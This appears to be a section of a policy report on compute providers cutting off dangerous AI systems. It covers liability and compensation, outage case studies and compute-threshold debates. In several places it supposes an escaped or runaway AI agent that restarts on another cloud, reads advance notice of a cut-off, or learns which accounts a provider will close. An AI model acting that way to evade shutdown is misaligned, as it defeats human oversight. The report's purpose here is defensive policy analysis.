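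Banks must report certain transactions that they suspect of involving crime, usually within 30 days. The law protects them from lawsuits over the report and over failing to tell the customer, though courts disagree about whether this protection requires a good-faith suspicion. Banks have a duty to report and risk little by reporting too much. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, and investigators can't follow up every one. A cloud company with a similar duty might flood officials with alerts about harmless chatbots. The protection doesn't cover closing an account, so a bank that closes the wrong one has to rely on its contract.

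The cybersecurity law lets a company monitor its own systems and share technical signs of an attack, such as a hostile IP address. Nobody can sue the company for doing so if it follows the law's rules, which include removing irrelevant personal details. The law also permits defensive measures, but it doesn't protect companies from lawsuits over them. A cloud company could therefore safely warn its competitors about the software firm's agent, which would help them find other copies, but it would have no special protection for stopping the agent. Congress gave the law an expiry date and let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 before extending it briefly, so companies cannot count on it indefinitely.

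A provider might also use Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act as a defense. It protects online services that act in good faith to restrict access to material they find objectionable, and an appeals court has applied it to security software that blocks unwanted programs. But stopping a customer's machine goes further than restricting access to material, so a court might not extend the protection to it.

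### Immunity, strict liability or public compensation

The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the AI Kill Switch Act would not protect a company whose customers sue it for obeying an emergency order, and it would not compensate anyone. Officials would consider a company's good-faith efforts to comply only when deciding how much to fine it.

A company that obeyed a valid order would have other defences. AWS's agreement, for example, excuses it from failures caused by "acts or orders of government". Google's equivalent clause covers events beyond its reasonable control but does not list government orders, so its application to them is more open to dispute. Either company would have a weaker defence if it shut down a whole service to be safe when the order covered only one account.

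Supporters of immunity can point to the example in which the provider never acts. A provider that fears a billion-dollar lawsuit from its largest customer will wait for certainty, and by then the agent may have moved. Immunity would also be simple to apply, because the engineer on duty could cut off a customer without asking a lawyer first. It would matter most for large negotiated contracts, but those are also where it would be easiest to abuse.

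The main danger is that a provider would use an alarm as a pretext to harm a competitor. A better safe harbour would cover only a provider that recorded reasonable grounds at the time, chose the mildest measure likely to work, and restored service or sought an independent review within a few days. It could also require stronger evidence from a provider that sells a competing model. These conditions would give the provider some reason to avoid careless cut-offs, though the customer's lawyers could dispute whether it had met each one.

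Some evidence suggests that lawmakers could agree on safe harbours more easily than on stricter rules. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 American experts over three rounds in early 2025. The experts had little enthusiasm for most of the 11 kinds of measure they considered, and rated mandatory audits and safety standards among the least promising. However, Romanosky and colleagues suggest safe harbours for researchers, not for cloud companies, and the experts answered before the attack on Hugging Face.

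Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. If the provider in the example had to pay for all the harm and half the cost of a cut-off, it would cut off the customer once the chance of harm reached 2%, close to the ideal threshold of 4%. Victims would not have to prove carelessness, and the provider would have a reason to invest in better detection.

Strict liability suits developers and deployers better than compute providers. Developers and deployers choose what the system does, and the developer can test it. A cloud company that had to pay for every harm caused using its machines might demand to inspect its customers' code, refuse small firms that could not buy insurance, or raise prices for everyone. Even a very large company might not be able to pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

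The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill on AI product liability, takes this narrower approach. According to Congress.wiki, the bill defines a developer as someone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and a deployer as someone who uses or operates one. A company that only rents out servers would probably fit neither definition.

Without public compensation, innocent customers would bear much of the cost of cut-offs. If providers acted on 25 alarms at the 4% threshold, each with a 4% chance of being true, they would cut off about 24 harmless customers for every dangerous one. The 25 cut-offs would cost $500 million and prevent an expected $500 million of harm, so society would break even. It seems unfair to make the harmless customers pay for everyone else's safety. Customers who expect compensation also have less reason to fight a cut-off.

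The US government pays poultry farmers for birds it orders destroyed to control avian flu. It does not pay for birds that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who reports an outbreak early receives more. A compute fund could likewise pay more to customers who report a runaway agent promptly, and nothing to those who ignore warnings.

Without a statute, customers could not count on the US Constitution's guarantee of compensation for property the government takes. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court refused to compensate oil companies whose depots in Manila the US Army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. A court might take the same view of an emergency order to switch off a data centre. Even the proposed British clause offers no compensation to an operator that simply obeys the minister.

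If taxpayers paid the whole $20 million in compensation, the provider would act on any suspicion, as it would with full immunity. The fund could instead charge the provider a small share of the cost of each mistaken cut-off. In the example, a provider that bears 1% of the harm from an attack should pay about 1% of the cost of a cut-off, or $200,000, whether the alarm proves true or false. If it paid only for false alarms, its threshold for acting would fall slightly, to about 3.8%. The difference is negligible, and lawmakers might reasonably prefer not to charge a company that has stopped a real attack.

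## What happens to everyone else who depends on the service?

Even a generous compensation fund would probably pay only the customer that lost its machines. That customer has users, some of whom run businesses with users of their own, and the provider may not know that any of them exist.

If the cloud company isolates the software firm's machine, the firm loses a security test, and perhaps a client waits a few extra days for a report. Withdrawing the model behind the agent would affect far more people. Suppose a hospital buys an automated phone service for booking appointments from a supplier that uses the same model. If the developer switches the model off, the service fails and the hospital's calls go unanswered. The hospital may never have known which model it was relying on. Yogesh Badwe, the chief security officer of the software company Druva, describes "a cascading dependency of vendors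 on each other" in Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency*.

Shutting down a popular model could clearly do serious damage, even if each user lost only a little. In a hypothetical case where ten million people use a model at work and each loses half an hour of time worth $20 an hour, the shutdown costs $100 million. The AI Kill Switch Act would treat that much economic damage as a reportable incident if an AI system caused it. Many of those people would catch up later or use another tool, which would reduce the loss.

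### The AWS failure of October 2025

Accidental outages are the best evidence of how far such damage spreads. One of the largest began late on 19 October 2025 in AWS's Northern Virginia region, which InfoQ (2025) calls the company's most popular.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to DynamoDB, a database service that customers and many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in DNS, the internet's directory of names. AWS runs several copies of the software that updates DynamoDB's DNS entries. One copy fell behind and overwrote a newer set of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old sets, then deleted the set in use. This left DNS with no address for DynamoDB, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

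They restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the whole disruption lasted fourteen and a half. Meanwhile, the system that manages AWS's servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts expired before finishing and had to be queued again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, but customers could not reliably start new servers until the early afternoon. A provider that deliberately stopped a large service might have similar trouble restarting it.

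More than 2,500 companies saw a surge in problem reports, according to figures from the tracking site Downdetector cited in Information Age. TechRadar's *Downtime caused historic issues in 2025* (2025) says the measurement company Ookla counted over 17 million user reports worldwide, though a report could mean anything from a failed payment to a frozen game. The Independent reported problems at Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. The outage also affected HMRC, the British tax authority. People who called companies that use Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence.

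During the AWS outage, thousands of customers lost part of the service, but servers they had already started kept running. A provider that closes a customer's account stops those servers too, and may leave that customer with no service at all. The AWS figures therefore overstate how many companies would be harmed if a provider cut off a typical tenant, and understate the harm to that tenant. If the tenant were a large AI developer, the harm could be both widespread and severe.

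During the outage, AWS customers could not open or update support cases for almost three hours. AWS had moved its support centre to another region, but a faulty account check then locked out legitimate users. A bakery that a provider had wrongly cut off would need a way to complain without using its suspended account. Some customers with servers in other regions also had trouble logging in, because part of the login system depended on Virginia. Renting servers in a second region would not have been enough to protect them.

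### Three AI services fail on one morning

On 3 September 2026, Grok, Claude and ChatGPT all had problems within about two hours of each other. The times below come from Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and, for Claude, from the copy of Anthropic's status notice in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026).

| Service | Time of the problem (Pacific Time) | Company's explanation |
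|---|---|---|
| Grok | From 6:30 am, for about three and a half hours | Outage at its Memphis data centre |
| Claude | About 6:26 to 9:16 am | Infrastructure issues |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | About 7:30 to 9:55 am | A routing error |

SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to its "compute partners", but did not name the partners. Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it rents the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. SpaceX's stock-market filing, which Willison quotes, shows that Anthropic also has capacity at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training its next model. The two rivals therefore share sites, so one fault could affect both. But eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* found that no company had linked the incidents, and ITPro adds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their clouds that day. ChatGPT's failure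 at around the same time may have been a coincidence.

The failures soon reached products built on these models. The coding tool Cursor, which uses models from several companies, blamed its problems on Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Having several suppliers did not prevent disruption at Cursor when two of them failed together. Switching from Claude to ChatGPT at eight o'clock that morning would not have helped a company either, because both services were failing.

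Users mostly had their services back by lunchtime, with little to repair. OpenAI warned only that some people who controlled Codex from a phone might need to pair it again. A deliberate withdrawal could last much longer, because someone has to decide that the model is safe before it returns. Users of Fable, for example, waited 18 days in June 2026.

An earlier incident comes closer to a mistaken cut-off, because an automatic safety measure disrupted a large customer that was doing nothing wrong. On 23 July 2026 a maintenance failure at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted ChatGPT and other services (OpenAI, 2026). The services had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, caused a second wave of disruption. Traffic returning all at once after the outage may have triggered the defences, since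 it can resemble such a flood. Full recovery took another three hours.

AWS had a similar problem in October 2025. Its automatic health checks kept removing working machines from service until engineers turned off part of the system. AWS then decided to limit how much capacity one of its load balancers (which spread traffic across servers) can remove this way. Providers could put a similar limit on automatic cut-offs for dangerous AI, so that software could isolate a few machines by itself but would need a person's approval to stop a thousand. An agent with machines in many accounts might benefit from the delay, so someone who can give approval would have to be on duty at all hours.

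### Two customers that Microsoft cut off

Microsoft deliberately withdrew services from two large customers in 2025. Neither case involved a runaway AI system, but both show how customers respond.

Nayara Energy runs India's third-biggest refinery and about 6,600 filling stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara, and on 18 July 2025 the European Union included Nayara in its sanctions on Russia. A few days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams messaging. S&P Global quotes Nayara's complaint that the suspension was "abrupt and unilateral" and kept the company from its own data.

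Nayara hired the Indian company Rediff to provide email, but Rediff could not recover the old messages, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara also went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had broken its contract. The court issued a notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, WorldECR (2025) reports. The court then closed the case but left Nayara free to return if the problem recurred.

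The refinery had to reduce its output in the same period, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. A refinery can apparently manage for a week without its usual email, but it might not if it lost an AI system that schedules its deliveries or runs its equipment.

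Microsoft's other case concerned Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company began a review and found evidence that supported parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees on 25 September that Microsoft had disabled "specified" subscriptions. The company had told Israeli officials of its findings late the week before.

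Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the review had used only the company's business records and had not opened the customer's data. He thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. This supports the view that a provider can often act on an outside complaint and its own billing records, though Microsoft took seven weeks to act in this case.

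The unit appears to have moved the recordings, up to 8,000 terabytes of data, out of the Netherlands before the cut-off and within days of the newspaper report, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. Microsoft's cut-off took away some of the unit's tools, but the publicity had given it time to save what it valued most. A provider that publicly investigates a dangerous AI system would give the system's owner, or the system itself, the same opportunity.

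The unit's other work was less affected. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025) reports that most of the Israeli military's contract with Microsoft stayed in place. Smith promised that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Nayara, by contrast, lost the email and data that its whole staff used every day.

### Customers look for other suppliers

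After the AWS outage, customers debated whether to spread their systems over several regions or leave the public cloud. The Microsoft cases gave governments another reason to worry, because they showed that an American company could withdraw services from a foreign military and a major energy supplier. Lawfare comments that private companies, as well as governments, may now use "kill switches".

In India, the Nayara case became part of a national argument about foreign software. Dataquest reports that a government minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, moved his official work to the Indian company Zoho and urged others to choose Indian products.

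European organisations have made similar demands. In March 2025 Airbus and dozens of other companies and trade groups asked the European Commission to favour European suppliers of cloud computing and other technology. That October the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Its chief prosecutor had reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him, although Microsoft denied cutting off the court.

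In Britain, Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked ministers after the AWS outage whether they were concerned that "seemingly key parts of our IT infrastructure are hosted abroad" (DIGIT). She also asked why the Treasury had not designated AWS a "critical third party", a status that lets financial regulators oversee important suppliers. Computer Weekly (2025) reports that the Treasury had been able to make such designations since January 2025.

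These are sensible precautions against an outage or a political dispute, but they can make it harder to stop a dangerous AI system. A company that runs a model on its own servers has no compute provider to cut it off. A company that uses two clouds may have set up its software to restart automatically on the second when the first fails. If the dangerous system is that company's AI agent, it would then restart on the second cloud within minutes of being cut off by the first, even if the agent did nothing to evade the cut-off.

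Domestic computing has a more mixed effect. Using British data centres would give an American official less power over British hospitals and a British minister more. An agent that crossed borders would still be a problem for both governments, because more countries and companies would have to act together.

Backups make a cut-off safer if they keep customers' work going without restarting the dangerous AI. If a hospital can book appointments with a different model, or by telephone and on paper, its provider can more easily stop the dangerous model. In the example of the $20 million cut-off, good backups might reduce the cost to $2 million, which would lower the threshold for acting on an alarm from a 4% chance that it is true to 0.4%. But if the same agent can also restart elsewhere, the chance that the cut-off prevents the harm might fall from 50% to 5%, which would put the threshold back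 at 4%. Customers should therefore have another way to do the AI's work, and providers should ask them to switch off automatic restarts for agents.

### Limiting the damage

Providers and developers have already used graduated measures. Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli unit's subscriptions instead of ending the whole contract. During its outage, AWS slowed background jobs to prioritize requests where someone was waiting for an answer. In an emergency, an AI developer could similarly suspend agents that work alone for hours but continue to answer short questions. This would help only if the agents were the source of the danger.

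Customers can also fall back on an older model. Anthropic kept its older models available in June 2026, and most Claude models recovered before the most advanced ones on 3 September. Some users therefore had an alternative both times, though neither event was a planned test. Software tuned for one model may work badly with another, and millions of users switching at once could overload the older model. The older model may also have the same weakness. In Anthropic's tests after the Fable jailbreak, several weaker models found the same software flaws.

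Exemptions for hospitals and utilities are harder to arrange. O'Brien and colleagues recommended lists of critical customers in 2023, but no provider is known to have used one in an AI emergency. The US government came closest in June 2026, when it let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, but only after two weeks without it. To exempt hospitals, a provider would also need to know which of its customers supply them. The company that runs a hospital's appointment line may look like any other small software business.

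Electricity companies have long kept lists of customers to protect during planned blackouts, but these lists can be wrong. In February 2021 Texas utilities cut power to some natural gas facilities because their owners had not registered them as critical. This reduced the supply of fuel to power stations and made the shortage worse. A compute provider's list would need regular updates, and it should not protect a listed customer's AI agent if that agent is attacking others. If the customer were a hospital, for example, the provider could isolate the agent and leave the hospital's other services running.

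Rehearsals are common in other parts of computing. For years, Netflix has deliberately switched off some of its own servers during normal operation to check that viewers don't notice. British banks must set a maximum time that an important service may be down, and had until March 2025 to comply fully with the rules, according to ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. The rules for critical third parties apply to a cloud company only after the Treasury designates it. A bank that plans for outages should also plan for a supplier that deliberately stops an AI service and won't say when it will resume.

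Many companies are probably not ready to lose an AI service they depend on. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Jackson argues that damaging AI incidents may become routine, and that companies and countries able to withstand them could overtake rivals that adopted AI sooner. If so, businesses would have a commercial reason to practise working without their AI systems.

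Providers and customers can also agree in advance on the terms of a cut-off. After the Nayara dispute, Microsoft promised its public-sector and critical-infrastructure customers in India clearer notice, ways to escalate a dispute, and interruptions proportionate to the problem, according to Outlook Business. It also promised to go to court where appropriate to preserve customers' access to their data. These commitments mainly concern orders from foreign governments. In an AI emergency, advance notice could be dangerous if the customer's AI agent might read it. An agreement about such emergencies would need to let the provider isolate a machine first and then immediately call a named person at the customer.

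*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes extending such planning to the whole industry. A public authority would describe possible crises, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and drills would test them. If a cloud company planned to stop a developer's servers within ten minutes and a hospital needed an hour to move its patients' records to another system, they could discover the problem before an emergency.

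Nobody has tried the registry, and Mengesha expects companies to resist it because fixed triggers would limit their freedom to decide. One suggested incentive is a bond that a company would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. The bond would discourage hesitation, but it could also encourage companies to set their triggers so high that they are never met, so the authority would have to review the triggers as well as the plans. Mengesha would let the authority restrict access to the plans, which would also make it harder for an agent to learn which accounts a provider intended to close first.

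## Why do rules on computing power reach technologies other than AI?

The chips that run AI models can also forecast the weather, simulate how a drug binds to a protein, draw the images in a video game and mine some cryptocurrencies. A law that regulates computing hardware to control AI therefore applies to its other uses too, unless the law exempts them. A weather service with a large enough computer could have the same duties as an AI laboratory.

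Rules on computing power reach other technologies because some of them need the same kind of arithmetic as AI and can use the same chips. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, recounts that graphics processing units (GPUs) began in the 1970s as hardware for video games and animation, and that researchers started using them for neural networks in the 2000s. A GPU can do many multiplications at once, which suits neural networks because most of their work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Simulations of air, water and molecules also break down into many small calculations that a GPU can do at once.

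*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) estimates that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A carefully written rule could therefore leave almost all other users of computing unaffected. But a rule can still reach other technologies if it measures only computing capacity, binds the suppliers of chips, power or networks, or defines AI to include robots and vehicles. Officials may also find new uses for the customer checks it creates.

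### What counts as 10^20 operations per second?

SB 1047, President Biden's 2023 order and Senator Romney's 2024 bill all set the threshold for a large computing cluster at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster needs 100,000 chips to reach that threshold if each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, but only 20,000 if each performs 5 × 10^15.

The count also depends on numerical precision, because the same circuits can handle about twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit ones. Some chips can skip certain zeros, a technique called sparsity, which can double the theoretical speed again. The table gives rounded figures for Nvidia's H100 and for the fastest early version of its successor, Blackwell.

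| Chips needed to reach 10^20 | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Blackwell | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

One new generation of chips cut the size at which a cluster becomes regulated by 60%, measured at the same precision. The choice of precision and sparsity can change that size by a further factor of four.

El Capitan, a US government supercomputer in California that simulates nuclear weapons, could fall below or above the threshold depending on how its operations are counted. It has about 44,500 AMD chips. On the 64-bit numbers common in physics, its theoretical maximum is about 2.8 × 10^18 operations per second, less than 3% of the threshold. On 8-bit numbers, the chips could reach about 8.7 × 10^19, just under the threshold, or about 1.7 × 10^20 with sparsity, well over it.

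In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a more exact test for which companies would have to report their clusters every quarter. A cluster would need links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2024). The condition "without sparsity" would exclude a machine like El Capitan.

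The words "for AI training" probably exclude chips that cannot train a model, such as those in Bitcoin-mining machines, which can do only one kind of calculation. But the phrase refers to what a cluster could do, whatever its owner uses it for. A weather service with more than 100,000 H100s connected by fast links would have to report them even if it had never trained a model.

The networking condition also excludes users whose machines can work separately. A film studio may not need fast links between its machines, because each can draw its own frames. The condition would not exclude the weather service, whose machines must constantly exchange results about neighbouring parts of the atmosphere.

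Romney's U.S. Senate bill had looser wording. It defined a covered data centre as machines in one place that can perform 10^20 "integer or floating-point operations per second", "including those" with fast links for training advanced AI models. A court could read the part after "including" as an example, and a data centre would then count even if it had nothing to do with AI.

On that reading, a Bitcoin mine might qualify. A modern mining machine makes about 200 trillion guesses a second, so if each guess takes 3,000 simple integer operations, fewer than 200 machines would together pass the threshold. A court would probably reject this result as contrary to the bill's purpose, but the drafters could have prevented the argument by deleting "including those".

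Neither proposal would have burdened many organisations outside AI at first. Romney's bill would have required the owner of a covered data centre to report only its location and the owner's name. The Commerce Department thought no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. The department also expected to update the technical conditions as technology advanced (Federal Register, 2024). Without updates, its rule would have covered smaller clusters with each new generation of chips.

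Some proposals would set much lower thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, four of which set numerical limits. The strictest would require licensing or monitoring above 16 H100s, which fit in two ordinary AI servers. A university biology department might own that many. Another would start at 10^17 operations per second, the speed of 100 H100s working with 16-bit numbers. An exemption for scientific work would matter far more at these levels than it does at 10^20 operations per second.

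### Suppliers of chips, power and networks

A duty on a supplier can reach further than a duty on the owner of a cluster, because the supplier may not know what its customer will do. Romney's bill would have required sellers of certain chips to check their foreign customers, including where the customer would use the product and who ultimately owned the company. It identified the chips by their export-control codes. One code covers advanced AI chips, but another is much older and includes fast analogue-to-digital converters, which engineers use in radar and test equipment. Companies that sell those converters would have had to follow rules about their customers written by an AI safety office.

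American export controls on chips have already affected gamers. Sastry and colleagues describe the controls as aimed at data-centre chips, with exceptions for consumer products. But when the government tightened the rules in October 2023, it changed how it measured processing power, which put Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090, over the limit. Nvidia then made a slower version for China.

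Sastry and colleagues discuss a narrower method, in which a chip could communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips. This wouldn't affect gamers, because games don't need thousands of connected GPUs. It would restrict anyone building a huge training cluster, as well as a climate laboratory whose simulation needs thousands of fast links. Sastry and colleagues accept that such limits could accidentally affect other work.

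Electricity suppliers have even less information. A utility can measure how many megawatts a data centre uses, but it can't easily tell whether the power is running AI or processing bank records. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's power company, asks customers what they will use the power for. It has a separate rate for businesses with at least 50 kilowatts of cryptocurrency-mining equipment. If a customer requests a connection for another purpose and Hydro-Québec finds it mining within five years, different connection costs apply.

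A utility could ask about AI in the same way, but the answer would be less reliable because a cloud company, unlike a cryptocurrency mining company, usually cannot see what its machines are running. It rents the same server to a drug company one week and an AI developer the next. Network operators have a similar problem in an emergency, since cutting the line to a building disconnects every tenant that depends on it.

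### When the definition of AI includes a machine

The AI Kill Switch Act would regulate AI directly, but its definition of an AI system is very broad. The U.S. House text includes any "system, software, hardware, tool, or other utility that operates autonomously" by using AI. Taken alone, this wording covers warehouse robots, self-driving tractors and some vacuum cleaners. Representative Lieu has physical machines in mind. CFO Dive quotes him on AI that takes actions such as "controlling transportation systems".

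The bill's other tests exclude most of these machines. A robot vacuum cleaner would be exempt because its maker used no more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop it. A surgical robot might exceed that threshold, but its maker would still be exempt if it earned less than $500 million a year from the technology. The bill also exempts anyone who operates or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, so a university could keep its experimental robots.

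A large robotaxi company is the most likely exception. It might spend more than $100 million on computing to develop its driving system and collect more than $500 million in fares. Since passengers order the cars through an app, officials could argue that the company offers the system as a hosted service. An emergency order could then require it to stop its cars. Unlike a chatbot, a car on a motorway can't safely stop immediately and has to pull over first. The bill mentions disruption to critical infrastructure, but not the danger of stopping a moving machine.

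A carmaker that uses another company's large model for its dashboard voice assistant would be harder to classify. The bill covers companies that operate a system that includes such a model, but the revenue must come "from such technology". The carmaker could argue that people pay for the car and that the voice assistant earns almost nothing.

One advantage of the $100 million test over a fixed number of operations is that $100 million buys more computing as prices fall, so the threshold rises without a change in the law. A model of a given size may eventually fall below it, whereas the 10^20 threshold takes in smaller and smaller clusters.

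However, officials could broaden the bill's definitions in their yearly updates. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, recommend a purpose clause to prevent this kind of overreach. Such a clause might let officials add only the most advanced models or those that substantially increase a named risk. The Kill Switch Act has no such clause. It requires officials to weigh the burden on small businesses and the system's capabilities, but a robot maker could not cite any sentence that limits future rules to frontier models.

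### What happened to bank customer checks

Egan and Heim borrowed the idea of checking compute customers from banking, so the history of American banking rules is a fair test of the fear that such checks will spread.

| Year | What changed | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Congress required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions | Tax evasion and organised crime |
| 1992 | Congress authorised rules on reporting suspicious transactions | Money laundering |
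| 2001 | Congress required banks to verify new customers' identities | Terrorism |
| 2013 | The Treasury confirmed that the rules covered cryptocurrency exchanges | Money laundering |
| 2018 | Banks had to start identifying the people behind many corporate customers | Shell companies |

The rules now serve more purposes and apply to more kinds of business than they did in 1970. They also cover more ordinary transactions, because the Treasury set the threshold for cash reports at $10,000 in 1972 and has never raised it. Adjusted for inflation, it would now be nearly $80,000. Financial institutions file about 20 million of these reports a year.

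The long-term trend has been towards more checks, although public opposition can stop or reverse a rule. In 1999 regulators withdrew a proposal to make banks build profiles of their customers' normal transactions after receiving more than 200,000 public comments, most of them hostile. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from a separate duty to report their owners to the government.

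Compute checks have begun to follow the same pattern. The US plan to identify foreign cloud customers began in 2021 as a measure against hackers, and in 2023 Biden added reports on AI training. Barnett and colleagues suggest strong identity checks on other services that a rogue AI might use, including online financial services and freelance work sites. Customers might have to prove that they are human. These checks could make it harder for an escaped agent to earn money and rent servers, but people such as freelance translators would have to pass them too.

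Sastry and colleagues acknowledge the worry that even a high threshold for customer checks could eventually cover much of the AI industry. A threshold set in operations could also become outdated much faster than one set in dollars. Inflation took about half a century to cut the value of the $10,000 limit by 87%, while a single new generation of chips cut the size of a 10^20 cluster by 60%.

Even if the threshold stayed up to date, officials could find new uses for the records. A list of who rents computing power, how they pay and who owns them would interest tax inspectors and copyright owners as well as AI regulators. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale and non-AI computing, collecting as little information as possible, and reviewing the rules at least once a year. Given the banking history, it seems worth adding a legal limit on who may use the records, because an annual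 review could expand the checks as easily as reduce them.

### Does computing power measure danger?

These side effects might be worth accepting if computing power were a good guide to which AI systems are dangerous. Sastry and colleagues, like Heim and colleagues, favour controlling computing power because chips are easier to find, count and withhold than ideas or data. They also consider the amount of computing power one of the most reliable signs of a system's potential impact.

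They compare chips to uranium, which is harmless as ore and dangerous when highly enriched. They admit the analogy is imperfect because enriched uranium has a narrower range of uses than a highly capable AI model. This difference matters for how far the rules spread, because an inspector who finds highly enriched uranium can guess what it is for, but 50,000 GPUs could be for almost anything.

Hooker doubts that computing power tracks risk closely enough to support a fixed threshold. Better training data and methods have let small models outperform large ones. For example, Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Extra computing after training can also make a model more capable without adding to the amount used in training. Hooker found no published justification for the thresholds of 10^25 operations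 in European rules and 10^26 in American rules, and notes that researchers are poor at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.

Biden's order, for example, set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Training a model called xTrimoPGLM took about six times that many operations, but the model did not clearly pose more danger than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set.

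Defenders reply that regulators need to find the most capable models, which have usually been the ones that used the most computing power. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but predicts that new dangers will appear first at the frontier. Weil and colleagues add that if two models use the same amount of computing to answer a question, the one with more training tends to do better.

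Both sides can be right because they make different comparisons. Hooker compares good small models with weaker large ones, while the defenders look for the strongest model at a given time. A threshold may identify the first model that can do something dangerous but miss the small models that can do it a year or two later.

The evidence on small models has since become stronger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* takes up Hooker's argument and notes that developers can train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, or adapt an existing model using less than 1% of the original computing power. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined more than 5,000 models that anyone can download and found that the size needed to reach a given test score had fallen about tenfold in a year.

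Puri, a researcher at RAND, also estimated the computing power needed for disinformation, personalised email scams, voice cloning and deepfakes, using real campaigns as a guide. Ten Nvidia V100 chips, a model from 2017, would be enough for any of these uses and would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. The estimates assume that AI models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough, which Puri says is not fully proven. Test scores can also exaggerate what a model can do in practice.

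Puri then measured five ordinary uses of AI: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls, detecting spam and training recommendation systems. All five needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns, so a threshold low enough to stop the scammers would cover these legitimate uses too. As small models improve, lawmakers who rely on computing power alone will either miss dangerous systems or regulate far more harmless ones.

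Most recent proposals try to avoid this choice by adding other tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) accepts that computing power is easy to measure before a model exists, but recommends against using it alone. Weil and colleagues would use it as a first filter and then test what the model can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also calls it one tool among many. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that moves each year to select the top 5% to 10% of models on several measures, much as the European Union defines the risk of poverty relative to median income.

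*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) disagrees about the order of the tests. It keeps computing power as the main threshold because evaluations cannot anticipate every danger, and it would let regulators revise that threshold quickly. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) concludes that researchers have not reached a consensus. For deciding which developers need scrutiny, the combined approach has the stronger argument, because a capability test can exempt a harmless weather model that exceeds the computing threshold.

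The software firm's cloud company couldn't use any of these tests, because it can't see the model. A duty to act in an emergency could instead depend on conduct, requiring the company to isolate any machine that a verified complaint links to an attack. This rule would also cover hacking programs that don't use AI, but a cloud company should stop those too.
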